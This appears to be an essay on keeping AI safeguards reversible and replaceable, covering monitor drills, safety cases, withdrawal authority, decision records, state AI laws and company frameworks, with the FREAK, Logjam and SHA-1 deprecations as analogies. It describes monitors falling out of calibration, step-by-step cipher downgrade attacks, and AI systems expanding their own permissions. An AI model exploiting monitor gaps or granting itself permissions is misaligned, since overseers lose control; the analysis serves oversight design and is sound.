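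The rest of the system also changes. Carlucci and colleagues point out that a new model can change an agent's behaviour overnight while its monitor is still calibrated to the old one. Rolling back can create the same mismatch. A team that restores last quarter's monitor but keeps this quarter's model gets a combination nobody has tested. Drills are worth repeating after every change of model, data format or owner, which may be more useful than repeating them every six months.

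Drills rarely include customers, whose programs may fail when the old behaviour returns. Drills also tend to happen on weekday mornings, when everyone is at their desks, but a team can fix this by holding one at night.

### Safety cases as records

AI companies are starting to write safety cases, a more ambitious kind of record. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) traces these structured arguments to older safety-critical industries. In September 2026, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* proposed that companies be required to document safety before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. OpenAI called full safety cases an "aspirational north star" because it doubts that anyone can yet make them as rigorous for AI as for aviation or nuclear power.

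According to the Chinese financial news site Wallstreetcn, the argument should cover how training shapes the model and how the company contains and monitors it. Someone from another team then writes a *dissent report*, identifying flaws in the argument and estimating the risk independently, and the training team has to respond. The case then goes to senior leaders, including the head of safety and the chief scientist, any one of whom can veto the run.

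Several of the guidelines concern reversal directly:

- If nobody acknowledges a high-priority alert in time, the affected run pauses automatically.
- A new problem that could invalidate the safety case, such as a security flaw, sets off a prepared plan to pause every affected run.
- The company can trace where it has used a misaligned model, for example to generate training data or to grade other models, so that it can remove the effects. ITHome, a Chinese technology site, reports this one.

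The automatic pause is the best of these ideas. The trigger in Merrow's first record failed because one person was on leave. Under OpenAI's rule, that absence would have stopped the work. The pause requires a monitor with few false alarms, or staff will start acknowledging alerts without reading them.

OpenAI wrote these guidelines for itself and was still putting them into practice. Westover (2026), in *Safety-case-based pacing is not the right way to pace right now*, makes a broader criticism of proposals to let companies deploy a model only if outside auditors accept its safety case. He thinks nobody knows, even in theory, how to make a convincing case for a model capable enough to be dangerous, so the cases would rest on unprincipled judgement and, under commercial pressure, could become a stamp of approval. He also argues that a company that plans to stop only when danger is close may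 be less able to stop than it expected.

Westover is probably right that a safety case is weak evidence that such a model is safe. His criticism applies less to the parts of a record that deal with reversal, because a trigger, a tested way to stop and a named person with authority are most useful when the safety argument turns out to be wrong. A company unsure of its safety case should put more work into those parts.

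### Who may withdraw a deployment

The authority to stop is harder to find in public documents than the authority to start. Carlucci and colleagues used published safety frameworks, system cards, risk reports and laws to describe a generic AI company whose AI agents work on its own code. They then checked whether each control had someone to carry it out, a way for that person to learn what was happening, and a clear responsibility. They found about 50 gaps and inconsistencies.

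They found one named role that could expand deployment, by allowing temporary use of a model before an audit was complete, but none that could reduce it. They also found no one publicly named as having the power to pause, restrict or reroute a model, or as responsible for maintaining access policies, reporting incidents, or assessing catastrophic risk and producing the quarterly summaries.

Someone inside these companies may still be able to withdraw a model. Carlucci and colleagues stress that the owners may be undisclosed, and that their generic company combines documents from several real ones. Anthropic removed two models for everyone on the day the government ordered it to, so somebody there clearly had the power. It's less clear who could do the same in response to an internal warning, against the wishes of the people who launched the model.

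OpenAI's guidelines, published three months after the study, partly fill the gap by giving several senior people a veto. But they cover training runs, and vetoing a run before it starts is easier than ordering the withdrawal of a product that customers depend on. A company could fill the rest of the gap by adding one sentence to each launch record, naming the role that can withdraw the model without the approver's agreement.

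### How records fail

People often write records after the fact. A record written from memory tends to make the decision look more orderly than it was and to leave out alternatives that nobody considered. Runde, a member of the IBM team, thought late records would still be useful for sharing the design, which seems right as long as the record gives its true date. For safety mechanisms, the deployment software can reject changes to listed settings if they are submitted without a record number. Some engineers will then write a single line to get past the check, but their records will still have the right date.

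A team can also write too many records, and those about small decisions make the important ones harder to find. The IBM team's early records included one about a number that anybody could change in a configuration file, and Keeling had to keep telling colleagues that not every decision needed a record. A decision with none of the five sources of irreversibility doesn't need one.

Even a good record doesn't help if nobody rereads it. The IBM team had written down that its design would run into trouble above a certain number of users. Nine months after launch, the system began to struggle under the load. "This was in the ADR [architecture decision record] but we forgot about it," Runde said. The remedy is to turn the trigger into an automatic alert, as Merrow did the second time. According to ozimmer.ch, the decision-record template now has a machine-readable version, which would help. *Code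 as Agent Harness* (2026) goes further for AI agents, proposing that each approval, rejection or exception should update the rules for what the agent may do next.

Records of single decisions can also hide a slow decline. Carlucci and colleagues describe how exceptions pile up and staff delete monitoring rules that have never caught anything. Each change seems reasonable, and a reviewer who sees them one at a time will probably approve them all. A quarterly list of every loosening still in force, with its age, would make the trend much easier to see.

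Outsiders rarely see any of this, partly for decent reasons, since a record like Merrow's would show an attacker exactly what the log leaves out. Carlucci and colleagues suggest publishing summary figures, such as the time from alert to intervention, and giving the full data to a designated auditor in confidence. Gomez, Buick and colleagues (2025), in *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function*, propose auditors inside the company who report to the board and examine release decisions, escalation and the power to override controls. Such auditors can see more than outsiders but may be less independent, and an annual audit is slow for this industry. By the paper's estimate, a major release comes about every 110 days, so an auditor might not review a decision until three releases after it took effect.

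Engineers may also write less frankly if they expect a regulator or a court to read the record. A company can't remove that worry entirely, but it can let outsiders check a record's age without showing them its contents. The company publishes the record's hash on the day the team accepts it, as it would to protect logs against tampering. If the document is short, the company should add random characters before hashing it, so that nobody can guess the wording and check the guess against the hash. An auditor who receives the record two years later can then confirm that it is the one the team accepted at launch.

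## Whether weak safeguards become permanent

A good decision record makes a weak safeguard easier to replace, but many people doubt that companies will ever replace it. They reason that a company ships a weak safeguard because it has nothing better ready. Once customers have built on it and auditors are content that some safeguard exists, nobody has much reason to pay for a better one. If they are right, shipping a weak safeguard early could do more harm than waiting to ship a good one.

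AI safeguards have not existed long enough to test whether weak ones become permanent. Computer security has a longer history, and researchers have measured how many servers and programs kept using weak methods from year to year.

### Export-grade encryption

In the 1990s, US rules limited the strength of encryption that American companies could sell abroad. When a browser connects to a server using the encryption protocol now called TLS, the two first agree on a *cipher suite*, a set of methods for exchanging keys and scrambling data. To comply with the rules, the protocol's designers added "export" suites with keys of at most 512 bits. According to *Imperfect Forward Secrecy* (Adrian, Bhargavan and colleagues, 2019), only the US National Security Agency was supposed to be able to break keys of that size. The government relaxed the rules around 2000, but many servers kept accepting the weak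 suites.

In March 2015, researchers announced an attack called FREAK that exploited this:

1. A browser asks a server for ordinary encryption.
2. An attacker on the network between them changes the request, so that it asks for an export suite.
3. A server that still accepts export suites replies with a 512-bit key.
4. Because of a bug, the browser accepts the short key although it never asked for one.
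5. The attacker breaks the key and can read or change the traffic.

Breaking a key took about seven and a half hours of rented computing and cost $104, SecurityWeek reported.

Durumeric, Adrian and colleagues (2015) scanned the internet daily for exposed servers. On March 3, 36.7% of servers with certificates that browsers trusted accepted the export suites. By the last update of the researchers' website, the share had fallen to 6.5%. Most of the drop probably took about a week, since their list of affected sites is dated March 10. Among the million most popular domain names, however, the share fell only from 9.6% to 8.5%. A few companies that run very many servers had probably fixed them all at once, while the owners of individual sites were slower.

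A similar attack, Logjam, followed in May. It targeted Diffie-Hellman, a method by which two computers agree on a shared key, and it needed no bug in the browser. The server signed its part of the key exchange but not its choice of suite, so a browser couldn't tell that an attacker had switched the suite. Adrian and colleagues found that 8.4% of encrypted sites among the top million were vulnerable. Of these, 82% used the same 512-bit prime number, which was built into many versions of the Apache web server. After a week of computing on that number, the researchers could break a connection in about 70 seconds. Because thousands of sites shared this default, the researchers didn't have to repeat the week of computing for each one.

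Programs that needed the weak export suites explain little of why the suites lasted. *Coming of Age* (Kotzias, Razaghpanah and colleagues, 2018) studied 319 billion connections, recorded mainly at North American universities and research networks. In 2018 only 677 connections used an export suite, and those went either to one university's servers or to a videoconferencing product. Earlier use was surely higher, because operators had removed the suites from many servers in 2015. But they could hardly have done that within days if many programs had needed the suites.

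The export suites lasted because keeping them did no visible harm. Administrators could remove them in a few minutes, but they would see no benefit and would run a small risk of cutting off a forgotten old program. Browsers and other client programs still offered export suites in 28.19% of connections in 2012, and in 1.03% by 2018. A public attack, followed by scans that named the affected sites and browser updates that refused short keys, ended the practice. In 2024, Shadowserver's *SSL FREAK Report*, which helps network owners find weak machines, still listed servers that accepted export suites.

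### SHA-1

SHA-1 is a hash function from 1995. Websites prove their identity with certificates signed by companies called certificate authorities. The authority signs the certificate's hash, so an attacker who can create two certificates with the same hash (a *collision*) may be able to get the harmless one signed and use that signature on the fraudulent one. Researchers did this in 2008 with an older function, MD5.

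The first theoretical attack on SHA-1, published in 2005, needed about 2⁶⁹ hash calculations. That was roughly 2,500 times fewer than a random search, but still far too many to carry out. Stevens, Bursztein and colleagues (2017), in *The first collision for full SHA-1*, produced a collision with work equal to about 2⁶³ calculations. They blame the long delay in replacing SHA-1 largely on the belief that nobody could afford the attack.

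Competition between certificate authorities also kept SHA-1 in use. In August 2014, Chromium, the open-source project behind Google's Chrome browser, published a plan to phase out SHA-1 certificates. Its engineers explained that an authority that refused to issue them would lose customers to one that still did. The industry's own rules had discouraged SHA-1 since 2011 but set no deadline. Of the certificates Google had seen between 2012 and 2013, 4.13% used SHA-1 and were valid beyond the start of 2017. The share rose to 6.2% when Google included 2014.

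SHA-1 also had systems that depended on it, since some old versions of Windows XP couldn't read its replacement, SHA-2. This case fits the pessimistic account much better than export encryption does, because it combined dependent systems with a lenient standard and little pressure to improve.

Browser makers supplied the pressure. Microsoft was first, announcing in November 2013 that certificate authorities in its program had to stop issuing SHA-1 certificates in 2016 and that Windows would reject them from 2017. According to the Chromium engineers, the authorities didn't take this plan seriously because Microsoft had said the dates could change. Chrome's plan gave owners of sites with long-lived certificates a reason to replace them years before the final ban, because it marked a site as insecure if its SHA-1 certificate would still be valid after a certain date.

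Some authorities objected that nine months was too little warning. Another objection was that stopping new certificates in 2016 would be enough, because a collision attack has to happen before the authority signs, and the old certificates would expire by April 2019. Chromium's Ryan Sleevi replied that a browser can't tell when a certificate was issued, because authorities can backdate them and often did. That reply seems decisive, since authorities could use backdating to get around a deadline on new certificates.

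The Chromium Blog (2014) explained that Google wanted the web to abandon SHA-1 before anyone publicly demonstrated an attack. Google also wanted to avoid a repeat of 2011, when Chrome disabled MD5 and security software at schools and businesses stopped working. This time, browser makers phased out the old algorithm in steps. Mozilla's *Phasing Out SHA-1 on the Public Web* (2016) describes blocking SHA-1 certificates for some test users of Firefox first and adding more users as confidence grew. SHA-1's share of encrypted web use, as measured by Firefox, fell from 3.5% in May 2016 to 0.8% in October. When the block reached all Firefox users in February 2017, it affected well under 0.1% of web traffic, according to Mozilla (2017). Stevens and colleagues announced their SHA-1 collision that month.

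The forced change to SHA-2 meant that people whose browsers couldn't use it would see an error page instead of an encrypted site. Cloudflare's *SHA-1 Deprecation* put the share of such browsers at under 1% in the United States, but 6.08% in China and 5.39% in Cameroon. The browser makers also made exceptions. Mozilla let the certificate authority Symantec issue nine new SHA-1 certificates to the payment processor Worldpay, SecurityWeek reported, and Firefox kept accepting SHA-1 on companies' private networks. Both exceptions were narrow enough to leave the ban effective on the public web.

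Outside the web, SHA-1 is lasting much longer. In 2006, the US standards agency, NIST, told federal agencies to stop using it for digital signatures after 2010 (NIST, 2022). But it still allowed uses that a collision doesn't threaten, such as generating random numbers. NIST now wants SHA-1 gone entirely by the end of 2030, 25 years after the first attack. The government will then stop buying encryption products that contain it, a deadline NIST announced in 2022 to give manufacturers eight years' notice.

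In *Why do we need social singularity?*, Jedlička (2026) criticises stories of gradual AI catastrophe for including the feedback that strengthens a trend but not the opposition it provokes. The argument that weak safeguards become permanent also leaves out opposition. In the SHA-1 case, a few browser makers had a reason to object and the power to make everyone else comply.

### Designs that keep replacement possible

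*Cryptographic agility* is the ability to replace an encryption method without breaking the systems that use it. NIST's white paper *Considerations for Achieving Crypto Agility* (2025) recommends that organisations prepare by listing where they use each method and putting the method in a separate component, so that engineers can replace it without rewriting the programs around it.

TLS already had much of this agility in the 1990s, since browsers and servers could choose among cipher suites. That made it easy to add stronger methods, but it also let attackers use FREAK and Logjam to force connections onto weak ones that were still supported. Kotzias and colleagues found that browsers generally adopted new methods quickly and dropped old ones slowly. Agility therefore requires a plan for removing old methods and protection against outsiders who try to force the weak option. TLS 1.3, published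 in 2018, removed many old methods and made the server sign the whole negotiation.

An AI company would make the equivalent mistake if it improved a classifier but still let any customer use the old version by naming it in a request, because attackers would soon learn to do so.

A technique called GREASE deals with a different obstacle. When a browser lists the options it supports, a server should ignore any it doesn't recognise, but some faulty servers break the connection instead. Nobody notices until browsers add a better option years later and thousands of sites stop working. Chrome therefore inserts meaningless values into its list, as Kotzias and colleagues mention, so that a faulty server fails immediately and its developers fix it. This addresses the problem Thomson and Schinazi describe, in which tolerated faults become unofficial standards.

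A company could use the same trick for the notice it sends when a classifier blocks an answer. If the notice occasionally includes a harmless made-up field from the first day, customers have to write programs that ignore unknown fields, and the company can add a real field later with much less risk. The trick doesn't make removing a field any easier, though.

### Was the persistence a mistake?

A weak safeguard can last for twenty years without anyone having made an avoidable mistake. Stan Liebowitz and Stephen Margolis, the critics of the QWERTY story, made this point in *Path Dependence, Lock-In, and History* (1995) by separating three degrees of path dependence:

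- **First degree.** An early choice persists, but it is as good as the alternatives.
- **Second degree.** The choice turns out to be worse than an alternative, but nobody could have known that at the time. People regret it, although they decided sensibly with what they knew.
- **Third degree.** People knew of a better alternative and could have had it at an acceptable cost, but didn't take it.

Only the third degree is an avoidable mistake. Liebowitz and Margolis thought it rare, because somebody can usually profit by correcting it.

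Choosing SHA-1 in 1995 was at worst second-degree path dependence, since the attack came ten years later. Keeping it for some years after 2005 is also defensible. Carrying out the attack was still unaffordable, the replacement would have cut off many users, and browsers finished phasing out SHA-1 about when the first public collision appeared. But certificate authorities made a mistake by still selling long-lived SHA-1 certificates in 2014. By then they knew when Microsoft planned to reject those certificates, and many could have supplied a SHA-2 certificate at no extra charge. No single authority could profit by stopping, so the correction that Liebowitz and Margolis expect had to come from outside.

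The good timing was also partly luck. Stevens and colleagues recall that Flame, a piece of spying software discovered in 2012, forged a signature using an attack on MD5 that public researchers didn't know about. A government could have had a similar attack on SHA-1 years before 2017. Public research shows only the latest date by which a safeguard was broken, and an attacker may have broken it earlier.

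Export encryption comes closest to the third degree. After 2000, server operators had strong cipher suites, knew that the export ones were weak and could remove them with little effort. But nobody had published a way to force a modern browser to use the export suites, so the expected harm seemed tiny. An operator who thought about it could still have seen that the suites had no remaining purpose, though few had any reason to think about it.

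Famous cases are a biased sample, because researchers seldom write about a weak safeguard that somebody replaced on time. Security faults can disappear quickly when the repair breaks nothing. Kotzias and colleagues cite an estimate that Heartbleed, a 2014 bug that leaked servers' memory, affected about a quarter of servers. Within a month the share was under 2%. Operators only had to install an update, the danger was widely known, and no customer relied on the bug.

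### What the state AI laws fix

Lawmakers must choose between acting early with weak knowledge and acting late. David Collingridge described this dilemma in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). A young technology is easy to change, but its harms are hard to foresee, and by the time they are clear, the technology is hard to change. Critics of early AI laws fear that they will make today's immature safety practices compulsory and keep companies working on outdated tests. Supporters fear that if lawmakers wait for mature practices, there will be no rules when a dangerous model arrives.

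California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, mostly leaves the choice of safety techniques to developers. Its main duties fall on developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue that train a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. They have to publish a safety framework and follow it, report critical safety incidents within 15 days, and protect employees who report dangers. But each company writes its own framework, including the level of risk at which it would act. It can also revise the framework at any time, though it must publish any material change, with reasons, within 30 days.

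New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on January 1, 2027, follows a similar plan but allows only 72 hours to report an incident, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026). Fines for a first violation reach $1 million, or 0.2% of annual revenue for a company at the revenue threshold. An Illinois law also starts in 2027 and adds annual independent audits from 2028, the first such requirement in any state, as the law firm Morrison Foerster explains in *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026).

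These laws seem unlikely to make immature safety practices permanent, because they mainly set duties to write, publish and report. SB 53 does not force any company to keep using a bad test. The most rigid part is the computing threshold. If better methods produce an equally dangerous model with a tenth of the computing power, that model may fall outside the law. A California state department must review the definitions every year and can recommend changes, but only the legislature can make them.

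A better criticism is that the laws hold companies only to the rules they write for themselves. An auditor who checks a company against its own framework can find that it broke a rule, but if the company loosened the rule beforehand, the same conduct may no longer be a violation.

It is less clear whether a weak first law removes the pressure for a stronger one. California's law evidently didn't end the effort, since New York then set a shorter deadline and Illinois added audits. But New York's legislature had passed a much stricter bill in June 2025, before California's SB 53 became law. That bill would have forbidden companies to deploy a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, with fines of up to $10 million for a first violation. The governor negotiated changes that removed the ban and brought the bill closer to California's law. SB 53 may have served as a convenient lower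 standard, though industry lobbying and federal hostility to state AI laws would probably have weakened the bill anyway.

Laws can loosen too. The EU postponed its logging duties for high-risk systems before they had applied for a single day.

### How firmly companies hold to their own frameworks

Companies' voluntary safety frameworks have the opposite problem from SHA-1, since the people who wrote them can change them in an afternoon.

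Anthropic narrowed a requirement in its Responsible Scaling Policy in May 2025, shortly before activating stricter security for its new model. That security no longer had to withstand some kinds of theft by the company's own employees. Since 2023, the policy had also committed Anthropic to pause if its safety measures fell behind its models' abilities. In a larger change in February 2026, the third version dropped the promise to pause alone and separated what the company would do regardless of others from what it thought the whole industry should do. It also added regular public risk reports and a roadmap of safety goals.

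Anthropic argued that if one careful developer stops while others continue, the least careful ones set the pace. Certificate authorities had made a similar argument, and a single refusal would indeed only have moved customers elsewhere. But they were wrong to conclude that nothing could be done, because browser makers could reject everybody's SHA-1 certificates at once. Governments are the only obvious equivalent of browser makers for AI companies.

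OpenAI revised its Preparedness Framework in April 2025. The new version lets the company adjust its requirements if a competitor releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must announce any such change and judge that it doesn't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. The revision also removed persuasion from the list of dangers the framework tracks.

Regulation later brought part of that category back. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI requires companies to assess the risk of harmful manipulation, so OpenAI includes it in its *Frontier Governance Framework*, a separate document written to satisfy the EU code and California's law. The coverage is thin, and OpenAI describes its approach as exploratory. It expects monitoring after release to work better than tests before it. But the company now has to write something about manipulation, which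 it could otherwise have left out.

OpenAI describes this second document as meeting baseline legal requirements, while its Preparedness Framework covers practices that go further. Anthropic likewise has a compliance document for SB 53 that is separate from its scaling policy. Because the documents are separate, the law makes the minimum harder to abandon but leaves the more ambitious promises voluntary.

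OpenAI's procedure for changing its legal framework is better than nothing. Several senior officials can propose an update, the legal department oversees it, and material changes go to a committee of the board. The company assesses the whole framework at least once a year. When it accepts a model's risks, it has to write down the foreseeable conditions that would invalidate its reasons, much like the trigger in a good decision record. But the same procedure applies whether an update tightens or loosens the rules, and OpenAI promises only to publish its reasons within 30 days after the update, so outsiders may learn of a looser rule when it has already been in use for weeks.

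Both companies have tightened their practice as well. Anthropic imposed the unpopular 30-day retention rule, and OpenAI proposed safety cases for its training runs. Anthropic's 2026 revision also added a requirement for a risk report, which METR could then review. Over these two years, voluntary safeguards clearly did not become permanent. The companies strengthened some and weakened others, and the promises they weakened were the ones that might have stopped a company from training or releasing a model while its rivals carried on.

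### Making a safeguard hard to undo

If good safeguards are too easy to remove, a company or a legislature might deliberately make some of them harder to remove. People do this when they expect to be under pressure later. A company can promise customers in a contract that it will monitor for weapons misuse, or give an outside body a veto over removing a safeguard. Such a commitment gives up some option value to protect against a bad decision made in a hurry.

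A rough comparison shows when the exchange is worth it. Let *p* be the chance that the safeguard itself is a mistake, and *W* the cost of being stuck with it. Let *q* be the chance that pressure would remove a good safeguard if removal were easy, and *S* the resulting loss. Making the safeguard hard to undo is better if

(1 − *p*) · *q* · *S* > *p* · *W*

If *p* = 0.2, *W* = 30, *q* = 0.25 and *S* = 40, the left side is 0.8 × 0.25 × 40 = 8 and the right side is 0.2 × 30 = 6, so the commitment is worth making. If *p* rises to 0.3, the sides become 7 and 9, and the commitment is no longer worth making. The comparison assumes that a company would promptly correct a mistaken safeguard if it could. It suggests committing only to safeguards that people understand well.

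Security experts can recommend a safeguard that turns out to be weak. In 2011 an attack called BEAST threatened a common family of encryption methods, and experts encouraged server operators to switch to another method, RC4. Within two years, researchers had found serious attacks on RC4 too, and by 2015 the advice was to stop using it. Kotzias and colleagues found that RC4 use didn't rise much after BEAST, so the bad advice probably did limited harm, but a law requiring RC4 would have done more harm.

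Passwords are the other example. NIST guidance from 2003 encouraged organisations to make people change their passwords regularly. People chose weak passwords and altered one character each time, and in 2017 NIST advised against forced regular changes. Yet the payment-card industry's 2022 security standard still required a change every 90 days for some accounts. This outdated safeguard lasted because auditors checked for it. The encryption cases support that part of the pessimistic argument least.

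An *expiry date* lowers *W*, because nobody is stuck for longer than the chosen period. If it reduces *W* from 30 to 10 in the example with *p* = 0.3, the right side drops from 9 to 3 and the commitment is worthwhile again. But a good safeguard can expire by accident. A US law that protected companies when they shared information about cyberattacks lapsed at the end of September 2025, because Congress failed to extend it before a government shutdown. Congress revived it about six weeks later. A safer design for a safeguard against severe harm is to require a review on that date and keep the safeguard in place until somebody decides otherwise.

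Another solution is a rule that lets companies tighten safeguards immediately but delays any loosening. SB 53 could require companies to publish a looser framework 30 days before it takes effect, so that employees, customers and regulators have time to object. Companies could still tighten a framework at once and explain afterwards. A delay is enough, and a complete ban on loosening would have prevented Anthropic from relaxing Fable's strict early safeguards, which helped legitimate users. Companies would need an exception for removing a safeguard that was itself causing serious harm, such as one blocking emergency medical advice, but they could report its use the same day.

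Lawmakers also have to choose what to fix in law. Limits on an AI system's authority go out of date more slowly than technical methods. *AI Safety as Control of Irreversibility* (Shu and Wei, 2026) proposes three such limits: no power to make irreversible decisions, no direct control over critical resources, and no expansion of the system's own permissions beyond a limit that outsiders set. Shu and Wei prove that humans stay in control if these limits hold, but the proof nearly assumes its conclusion, and they expect the pursuit of efficiency to weaken the limits. Still, a rule that an AI system may not approve its own permissions could remain sensible through several generations of models, while a rule that names a particular classifier could be obsolete within a year.

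A company that has to ship a weak safeguard can give it an expiry date. Microsoft's deadline for SHA-1 had little effect at first because people expected Microsoft to postpone it. A company could instead build the stricter setting before launch and schedule it to take over on a published date, so that keeping the weak one requires a signed decision and a public reason. If the stricter version doesn't exist yet, the company can schedule a cruder measure, such as turning off the risky feature for new customers until the better safeguard is ready.
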